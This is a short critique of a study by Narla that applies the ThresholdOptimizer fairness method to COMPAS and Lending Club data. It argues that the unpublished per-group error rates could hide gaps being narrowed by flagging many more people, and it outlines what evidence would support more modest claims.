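The missing error rates matter because readers cannot tell from the published gaps alone whether ThresholdOptimizer narrowed them on COMPAS by flagging many more people of every race. Something similar happened on the Lending Club loan data. Narla found that the method nearly equalized predicted defaults across income groups by raising the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every group, although the actual rate was 20%.

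A reviewer could accept that, in one split of these 6,172 records, the method narrowed the gap in flagging between the larger racial groups for all three models. Narla would need evidence from court decisions to support a claim about criminal justice. A more modest claim about the method would need only the date filter, repeated splits and each group's error rates, which small changes to the existing code could provide.
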